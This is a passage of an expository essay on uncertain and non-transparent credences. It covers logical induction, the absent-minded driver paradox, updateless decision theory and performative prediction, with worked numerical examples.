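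In 1983, Daniel Garber built on Hacking's idea to explain how a discovery in logic can support a scientific theory. In Jeffrey's account of Garber's proposal, an agent assigns probabilities to claims about what a theory implies. Suppose an astronomer is 30% confident of Newton's theory of gravity. She thinks there is an 80% chance that it implies the truth about the tides if it is correct, and a 20% chance if it isn't. When she works out that the theory does imply this, her confidence in it should rise to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63, even though she has learned nothing about the tides themselves. Such a discovery can also count against a theory. Jeffrey remarks that if a theory of acupuncture implied the correct value of the gravitational red shift, we would suspect that it was inconsistent and implied everything.

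### The crossword solver

Allowing impossible worlds makes it easy to excuse too much. A person who hadn't ruled out a world in which it is sunny and windy but not sunny could be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo think that anyone who understands "and" has no excuse for this. So they would like to require agents to respect obvious implications but not the others.

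They show that no single set of credences can meet that requirement. In a long proof where every step is obvious, if your credence never drops from one line to the next, your credence in the conclusion must be at least as high as in the premise, however surprising the conclusion is.

Elga and Rayo's solution is to give an agent several sets of credences, each of which guides her in different circumstances. Suppose someone stuck on a crossword needs a six-letter word ending in MT. If you asked her whether "dreamt" was such a word, she would say yes at once. But the credences that guide her while she works on the crossword give a low probability to "dreamt" being such a word, so she leaves the squares blank. She has the information for answering your question but not for solving the crossword. Within each set, Elga and Rayo apply the rules of logic only to the sentences the agent is attending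 to, an idea they take from Haim Gaifman's work on "locally coherent" views.

Even this is a demanding standard. A poker player who is thinking about aces and hearts should be 16/52 confident that the next card will be an ace or a heart, since the deck has four aces and thirteen hearts, and one card is both. Elga and Rayo, who credit the example to Sinan Dogramaci, agree that a sensible player may not see this immediately.

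The crossword example supports the commenter in one respect, since the solver has a high credence that she can't access when she needs it. But on this view it makes little sense to ask which single probability guides her, because that depends on what she is doing.

### Credences on demand

A person asked for a probability she hasn't stored often starts from a feeling such as "pretty likely". Answers she produces separately may be inconsistent with each other.

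Suppose you ask someone how likely it is that Lisbon will be the capital of Portugal in 2100, and then how likely it is that Portugal will exist in 2100. She says 90% both times, without connecting the two questions. If she treats the answers as independent, she gives a 9% chance to Lisbon being the capital of a country that doesn't exist. When she notices this, she can rule that possibility out and rescale the others. Her credences become 0.81/0.91, or about 89%, for Lisbon and 0.90/0.91, or about 99%, for Portugal.

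The result can depend on which questions you ask, even though this looks like ordinary Bayesian learning. Suppose a woman has no idea how much a river will rise overnight. You ask her whether it will rise by at least 1 cm and whether it will rise by at least 10 cm. She gives each a probability of 1/2 and treats them as independent, so the four combinations of answers are equally likely. She then eliminates the impossible combination, in which the river rises by at least 10 cm but not by at least 1 cm, and her credence in a rise of at least 1 cm goes up to 2/3. If you had asked about every whole number of centimetres from 1 to 10, only 11 of the 1,024 combinations would have been possible. The river rises by at least 1 cm in ten of them, so her credence would have gone up to 10/11.

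She knows no more about the river in the second case than in the first. It is hard to believe that one of these figures was her credence all along and she only had to work it out. Facts about her may determine how she would answer each series of questions without determining a single credence about the river.

### Logical induction

If an agent may be unsure about π, we still need a standard for how unsure it should be. Garrabrant and colleagues propose one based on a stock market. A reasoner prices mathematical statements between $0 and $1 and revises its prices every day. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proven statements.

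Traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. The standard covers only efficient traders, meaning those whose strategies a computer can produce in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Such a trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit the market.

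This requirement is weaker than de Finetti's. It allows a bookmaker who happens to know the 87,653rd digit to win a bet on it, and rules out only methods that go on winning forever. For example, if the price of some statement kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60, making 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. A logical inductor's prices must therefore eventually settle down. Similarly, if the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed near 15 cents, a trader could keep selling shares and gain an average of about 5 cents on each. As long as nobody has an efficient way of predicting the digits, the prices must approach 10 cents, which is roughly the probability an ordinary person would have given.

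A logical inductor can also learn a pattern before it has proofs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) compares it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked results Srinivasa Ramanujan produced without proof. Once enough of them had turned out to be true, Hardy could trust new ones he couldn't yet verify.

They prove that, for any such theorem prover, a computer program can meet the standard. This seems to give the commenters who wanted a probability for everything what they were looking for, since a logical inductor has a probability for every sentence in its language. But on any given day its beliefs are a finite list of prices, and every sentence not on the list has a price of 0, so most of its probabilities that day are placeholders. A sentence and its negation may both be missing from the list, and then both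 have probability 0. The probabilities become coherent only in the limit, as the number of days goes to infinity.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their program has other drawbacks. It uses resources inefficiently and may take an extremely long time to acquire its good properties. It also isn't a method for making decisions, even about what to think about next.

### A choice not yet made

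An agent can calculate a digit of π without changing the digit, but calculating its own next choice can affect that choice. The driver would learn his α from the same calculation he uses to choose p. He can work out that the best policy is p = 2/3 and then that α is 3/5, but he learns α too late to use it in choosing p.

A faster computer doesn't remove this difficulty. If a program tries to predict its choice by first running a copy of itself, the copy will first run another copy, and so on, and none of them will ever choose. Somebody else with the same code and a faster machine could run the original program once and see what it does, as the seller of the boxes might have done with her buyer.

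There may also be nothing for the agent to find. Suppose the woman with the job offer does the opposite of whatever anyone tells her she will do. A friend who keeps quiet can predict her choice correctly, but any prediction she hears will be wrong, however much computing went into it.

Garrabrant and colleagues examine a version of this. They imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how confident you are that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, your credence in this very claim will be below 80%. If you become sure that it will be, your credence is above 80% and the claim looks false, but if you become sure that it won't be, your credence drops and the claim looks true. They prove that a logical inductor's price for such a claim approaches 80 cents, ending up so close that the reasoner can't tell which side of 80 it is on. More thinking brings the price closer to 80 but doesn't settle which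 side it is on. Once the time has passed, anyone, including the reasoner, can look at the price and see. The commenter said much the same about decisions.

Until then, the agent can estimate the probability. A logical inductor's price today approximately matches the price it expects later. The student's 0.5 is the same kind of estimate. It averages the credences he expects to have after deciding, so it is a sensible guess at a number he can't yet read, but he shouldn't use it for both options.

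### Not knowing one's own mind

Jane, the agent who had a credence of 1/2 in rain but was only 50% confident that she did, couldn't tell what she thought, even though she had nothing to choose or calculate. The logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed that a good reasoner who knows something should know that she knows it. A similar rule for credences would make them all transparent. Logical inductors come close to obeying such a rule. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, if a probability the inductor assigns lies within some range by a small margin, the inductor learns to be nearly certain that it does, and the margin can shrink over time. People have no such guarantee, so Jane might learn more about her credence by watching which bets she takes than by thinking harder.

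Suppose the alternative she has in mind is that her credence in rain is 0.7. Her estimate of her own credence is then 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.7 = 0.6. If someone offers her a $100 ticket on rain for $55, she should refuse it at a credence of 0.5 and buy it at 0.6. One argument for calling 0.6 her real credence is that she would use it if she thought about it. Good had a similar worry, that spreading probability over the credences you might adopt would be equivalent to having a single credence, their weighted average. Jeffrey disagreed, because the weights can express how willing you would be to act on each credence rather than your beliefs about which one you really have.

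Sometimes a person can read their probability but can't say where it came from. Jeffrey describes listening to a recording of Shakespeare performed by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. Before it starts, you think each is about equally likely. After a few words, you are 90% sure that it is Gielgud. What you heard is good evidence for this, but you couldn't describe that evidence.

This bears on whether people should put numbers on their beliefs. In *When (Not) To Use Probabilities* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of LessWrong, advised against turning a vague feeling into a precise figure when no numerical procedure lies behind it. Jeffrey similarly saw no point in working out your credences today if you won't need them until you have better information tomorrow. But vague feelings can contain more detail than people expect. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*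 (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues studied 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. When they rounded the forecasters' percentages to match common verbal categories such as "likely", the forecasts became consistently less accurate, so the finer distinctions carried information. Jeffrey Friedman later argued for explicit estimates in foreign policy in his book *War and Chance* (2019). The two positions are largely compatible, because the tournament's forecasters answered many questions and found out how they had done, while Yudkowsky was mostly concerned with one-off questions on which nobody gets feedback.

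### Can a credence guide you if you can't read it?

Someone who thinks of a credence as a guide to action, as Ramsey did, could object that a non-transparent probability isn't a credence. If the agent can't consult the number, it is hard to see how the number could guide the agent's actions.

One answer is that people can act on a credence without consulting it. A driver who slows down on a wet road acts on some degree of confidence that the car might skid, but she couldn't say what it was. If credences are dispositions to act, she has one whether or not she can state it. Elga and Rayo take a similar view of Watson. They ascribe credences to him without supposing that he looks them up. Their expected utility rule is a test of whether his choices are rational, and he can pass it without multiplying probabilities by utilities.

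This works well for Jane. If she regularly spends $49 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, but refuses the same ticket at $51, she is acting on a credence of 1/2 in rain, whatever she believes about herself.

Good's picture of a black box is less helpful. In his theory, a person puts in judgments such as "A is more probable than B" and gets out more judgments of the same kind. The box works with exact probabilities, but she never sees them. The host in the dinner example could use such a box to find that the chance of both guests coming was between 0.3 and 0.6. The exact numbers the box used would be part of the method of calculation, and we would have no reason to think that the host's behaviour depended on any of them.

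The objection seems right about the digit of π. Logic determines that the probability is 0 or 1, but the bettor pays $1 for her $10 ticket, so she is acting on a credence of 0.1.

The undecided driver is harder to classify. Suppose he will settle on p = 2/3, and someone asks him to bet on whether this is the first intersection. If he has to answer immediately, he may not be disposed to accept any particular odds, and then 3/5 is only the figure a well-informed observer would give, not yet his credence. But if he can think first, he will choose his policy, calculate α and bet at odds of 3 to 2. De Finetti and Savage had in mind an idealized agent who had already thought the matter through, so they could say that 3/5 was his credence from the start.

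But with enough time to think, Watson would solve Moriarty's problem. If the driver already has the credence he would reach after reflection, Watson seems to have his too, and so has no reason to look at the note. A defender of the transparency reply therefore has to explain why someone already has a credence that takes a few lines of algebra to work out, but not one that takes several hours of logic. The driver's calculation is much shorter, which may be a good enough reason, but then whether he has the credence depends on how quick he is at algebra.

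## How can an agent decide when it cannot read the probability?

The driver can't calculate α until he has chosen p. Fortunately, he doesn't need α to choose. An agent that can't yet read a probability can still know how it depends on what the agent does, and that is enough:

1. List the policies you could adopt.
2. For each one, work out what the unknown probability would be if you adopted it.
3. Use that value to calculate the policy's expected outcome.
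4. Adopt the policy with the best expected outcome.
5. Read off the probability that goes with it.

For the student, step 3 gives 8 for studying and 2 for not studying. He studies, and only then knows that his chance of passing is 0.9.

For the driver, the unknown probability in step 2 is the chance that a trip reaches the second intersection. That chance is p, and reaching it is worth 4 − 3p, so a policy is worth p(4 − 3p). This is the formula he used in the bar, so he continues two thirds of the time, and he can then work out that α is 3/5. (He shouldn't use α itself in step 3, because it counts intersections and he gets paid once per trip.)

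### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai, a LessWrong user, built a decision theory around choosing policies. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that causal and evidential decision theorists choose the act that is best according to their updated beliefs, while an updateless agent chooses the policy that is best according to its prior. McAllister (2011) describes the procedure in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Before using any input, the agent calculates the expected utility of adopting each possible rule for turning inputs into outputs. When an input arrives, the agent gives the output that the best rule assigns to that input. As long as it remembers the rule, it never has to calculate an expected utility again.

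A commenter in the *Stupid Questions Open Thread Round 4* summed the theory up as evidential decision theory without updating on what you perceive.

Wei Dai applied the theory to the driver by writing the driver's situation as a short "world program". The program contains the driver's decision procedure, S, and two random numbers, which we can take to be die rolls. If S returns "turn off" for the first roll, the payoff is 0. If S returns "continue" for the first roll and "turn off" for the second, the payoff is 4. If S returns "continue" for both, the payoff is 1.

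S assigns one of two acts to each of the die's six faces, so there are 64 possible versions. If S continues on k faces, the payoffs over the 36 pairs of rolls add up to 24k − 3k². This total is largest when k = 4, where it is 48. Fifteen versions of S continue on exactly four faces, and all are optimal. The driver can find them by comparing these totals, without considering which intersection he is at.

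Choosing this way also protects an agent from some of the bets described earlier. In Conitzer's variant of Sleeping Beauty, an evidential decision theorist accepted a bet on Sunday and then more bets in the white and black rooms, and was certain to lose 2. The later bets each paid −30 on heads and 10 on tails. An updateless Beauty compares complete plans for them:

| Plan for the later bets | Total on heads | Total on tails | Average |
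|---|---|---|---|
| Accept in both rooms | −30 | 20 | −5 |
| Accept only in the white room | −15 on average | 10 | −2.5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She accepts on Sunday, refuses afterwards and gains 3 on average. More generally, she can refuse every bet and get 0, so she will never choose a plan that is certain to lose money. This only works if she considers all the bets when she chooses.

### Estimating again after each choice

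The driver who kept correcting α and choosing again settled at p = 4/9. Each round takes him from p to 2/3 − p/2, which follows from combining the formulas for the best p and the correct α.

| Current policy | Correct α | Policy he moves to | Average payoff of a trip at the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/12 | 1.25 |
| 5/12 | 12/17 | 11/24 | 1.15 |
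| 11/24 | 24/35 | 7/16 | 1.20 |
| 4/9 | 9/13 | 4/9 | 1.19 |

Each move takes him to the other side of 4/9 and halves his distance from it. He started with the best possible policy, so re-estimating only makes him worse off.

A driver who starts at the end point won't notice anything wrong. A 2010 post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, on the blog The Big Questions describes Albert, who turns off with probability 2/3 at each intersection. When he recalculates, he arrives at the same strategy, although it gets him home on only 2/9 of his trips. He could get home on 1/4 of them by tossing a coin at each intersection.

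The driver's 4/9 is the best policy given the α it produces, while his 2/3 is the best policy once he counts how the policy itself affects where he is likely to be. Statisticians who study predictions that influence people call a choice like 4/9 stable and a choice like 2/3 optimal.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Economists came across the same distinction when they asked whether a published forecast could be accurate. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reports that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. He thought forecasting social events was fundamentally different from forecasting natural ones. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied with an analysis of prices, and Herbert Simon with one of elections.

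Suppose a ministry publishes a forecast of next year's wheat price. A high forecast leads farmers to plant more, which brings the price down. If the ministry forecasts a price of f, the price will be 12 − f/2. A forecast of 10 is wrong because it leads to a price of 7, but a forecast of 8 leads to a price of 8.

An accurate forecast always exists if the price changes smoothly with the forecast and stays between some minimum and maximum. The price can't be lower than the forecast if the ministry publishes the minimum, or higher than the forecast if it publishes the maximum, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range.

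The ministry may not find that forecast by trial and error. If it starts with a forecast of 10 and then publishes the previous year's price each year, its forecasts will be 10, 7, 8.5, 7.75 and so on, approaching 8 just as the driver approaches 4/9. But if farmers reacted more strongly, so that the price was 24 − 2f, a ministry that started at 9 would then publish 6, 12 and 0. A forecast of 8 would still be accurate, but the ministry's forecasts would get further from it each year.

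John Muth built on these results in his influential 1961 work on rational expectations, a theory Modigliani and Simon both came to view negatively. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports another criticism, that people's reactions are rarely smooth enough for the argument to apply. Suppose a candidate's supporters stay home when she looks safe, so that she gets 45% of the vote if the published forecast is 50% or more, and 55% if it is lower. Every forecast is then wrong, just as any prediction the contrary woman heard about her job offer would be wrong.

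A forecaster who only has to be right on average can do better. If she tosses a coin to decide between publishing 49.9% and 50%, the candidate's average vote will be 50%, which is almost exactly her average forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions affect them, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, a warning that a bank will fail may be accurate because it makes depositors withdraw their money. A forecast that the bank would survive might have been accurate too, and much better for everyone.

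### Stable and optimal predictions

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the problem for statistical models. A bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. People usually deal with such effects by retraining the model on new data. A model is stable if retraining wouldn't change it, because it already has the lowest expected error on the data that result from its use. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower expected error on the data that result from using that other model.

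One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on a model's prediction. In a simple case, if the model gives heads a probability of f, the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2f. The table shows the expected squared error of several predictions.

| Predicted probability of heads | Actual chance of heads | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.2500 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.1940 |
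| 0.74 | 0.748 | 0.1886 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

Someone who starts at 0.5 and keeps retraining will predict 0.7, then 0.74, and approach 0.75, which is stable and exactly right. But the prediction with the lowest expected error is 5/6, or about 0.833, which is too high. It has a lower expected error because it pushes the coin further towards heads, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

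Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining converges to a stable model if the data don't respond too strongly to changes in the model and the error function has a suitable shape. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the worst one, by as large a margin as you like, even when retraining converges to it.

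A shop can end up in this position. Suppose it can open for up to 10 hours a day. Opening for h hours costs h², and sales are 1.5h per hour because customers prefer a shop that is reliably open. At 10 hours, it takes in 15 an hour and makes a profit of 150 − 100 = 50. The owner treats 15 an hour as fixed and calculates that opening for 7.5 hours would raise his profit to about 56. But when he shortens his hours, sales drop to 11.25 an hour and his profit falls to about 28. He recalculates, shortens his hours again, and makes about 16. The only choice he would never want to revise is closing the shop, which is the least profitable option. Staying open for 10 hours would have been the most profitable.

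*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of learning methods reaches a generalized kind of stability without any assumptions about how people respond to predictions. It leaves open when stable models are also optimal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, compares the subject to Stackelberg games, in which one player moves first and the other responds. Like a good first mover, the owner of the shop should not treat the other player's current behaviour as fixed.

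### What the agent has to know

The owner can see that he takes 15 an hour. To choose the best policy, he also has to know what he would take if he kept different hours, which he may never have tried. Perdomo and colleagues generally assume that the decision-maker doesn't know how the data depend on the model. Retraining is attractive partly because it requires only data from the model in use. The driver is better off than the owner, because he can work out from the die and the map how every policy would turn out.

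Even with complete information, an updateless agent may have too many policies to compare, because each policy specifies an output for every possible input. Five yes-or-no observations can combine in 32 ways, so with only two possible acts there are more than four billion policies. Wei Dai described an agent that checks every policy, but he meant this as a simplification. He assumed that the agent had some way to estimate the consequences of its outputs when it couldn't prove them, and he regarded how to form such estimates as an open problem.

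The agent also has to work out what would happen under policies it won't adopt. The agent in the five-and-ten problem got this wrong when it concluded that taking the ten would leave it with nothing. We can easily replace S in the driver's world program and see what happens. But if S is a fixed program reasoning about itself, it has to work out what would happen if it gave an output that logic rules out.

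Someone also has to decide where S belongs in the world program. Wei Dai put it at both intersections, which assumes that the driver will follow the same policy at each. If we put S at one and a separate procedure, T, at the other, we get two agents who could follow different policies, as in Gilboa's version. Using S twice seems right for the driver, but it is harder to know whether to use it for both of two people who merely think alike.

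*Anthropic Decision Theory*, which adapts updateless decision theory to puzzles about self-location, suggests that agents' beliefs about how their decisions are linked can sometimes be self-fulfilling. If two people each believe that they will choose alike, and act on that belief, they may well choose alike. But this gives them a reason to adopt the belief only if each can expect the other to adopt it too.

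### Keeping to the plan

An updateless agent sometimes has to act against what it now believes to be its interests. In a case called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950.

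Now suppose the coin has landed heads. You know you won't get the $10,000, and paying will just cost you $100. According to LessWrong, causal and evidential decision theorists refuse to pay, although before the flip they would have seen the value of agreeing to. An updateless agent pays.

The driver's plan is much easier to defend because he always knew he would see an intersection, whereas the person who faces the predictor has learned that the coin landed heads. Even Piccione and Rubinstein, who left the paradox unresolved, thought that committing to the plan made in the bar was "obviously the normative rule of behavior". *Remarks on the absentminded driver* also argues that the driver only appears to have a reason to abandon the plan. Milano and Perea would disagree, since they think seeing an intersection does tell him something.

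Defenders of paying can point out that people who would pay do better on average. Schwarz rejects this kind of argument in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he criticizes a related theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. He considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, and most people who take both leave with a thousand. Schwarz still thinks it is rational to take both, because you get a thousand dollars more that way, whatever you see in the boxes.

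The two sides measure success differently. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often say one theory does better than another without defining what that means. He proposes comparing theories by how well a population would do if everyone were made to follow them. This standard is clear and may be right for someone designing an agent or teaching a class. But Schwarz could accept the results of this comparison and still deny that they determine what a person looking at two full boxes should do.

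### What should the driver believe?

Choosing by policy may seem to avoid the original puzzle rather than solve it. A driver who follows updateless decision theory gets home as often as he should, but he can still see an intersection and wonder whether it is the first, and the theory doesn't specify what he should believe. Wei Dai himself found this unsatisfying.

One answer is that the driver can work out his credence after he has chosen, as in step 5. He can have a credence without using it to choose a policy. An updateless agent can also behave as if it had updated. Suppose it must predict the colours of balls drawn without replacement from an urn containing five red balls and five white ones, and it scores higher for more accurate probabilities. The best policy gives red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw and, if the first ball is red, 4/9 on the second. A Bayesian who conditionalized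 on each draw would give the same probabilities.

We can do the same with the driver by asking him, at each intersection, how confident he is that it is the first. Suppose he continues with probability 2/3, and we fine him the square of his error. If he pays a separate fine at each intersection, the answer that costs him least on average is 3/5, which is the thirder's credence. If he pays one fine per trip, equal to the average for the intersections he has visited, the best answer is 2/3, which is the halfer's. The fines must be small, or he may change how he drives to reduce them. For example, if he always turned off at the first intersection, he could answer "100%" and never pay anything.

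So the driver can find the best answer under either system of fines, just as he can find the best way to drive. But choosing by policy gives no reason to prefer one system of fines to the other, and someone who thinks only one of the two numbers can be his real credence will want such a reason.
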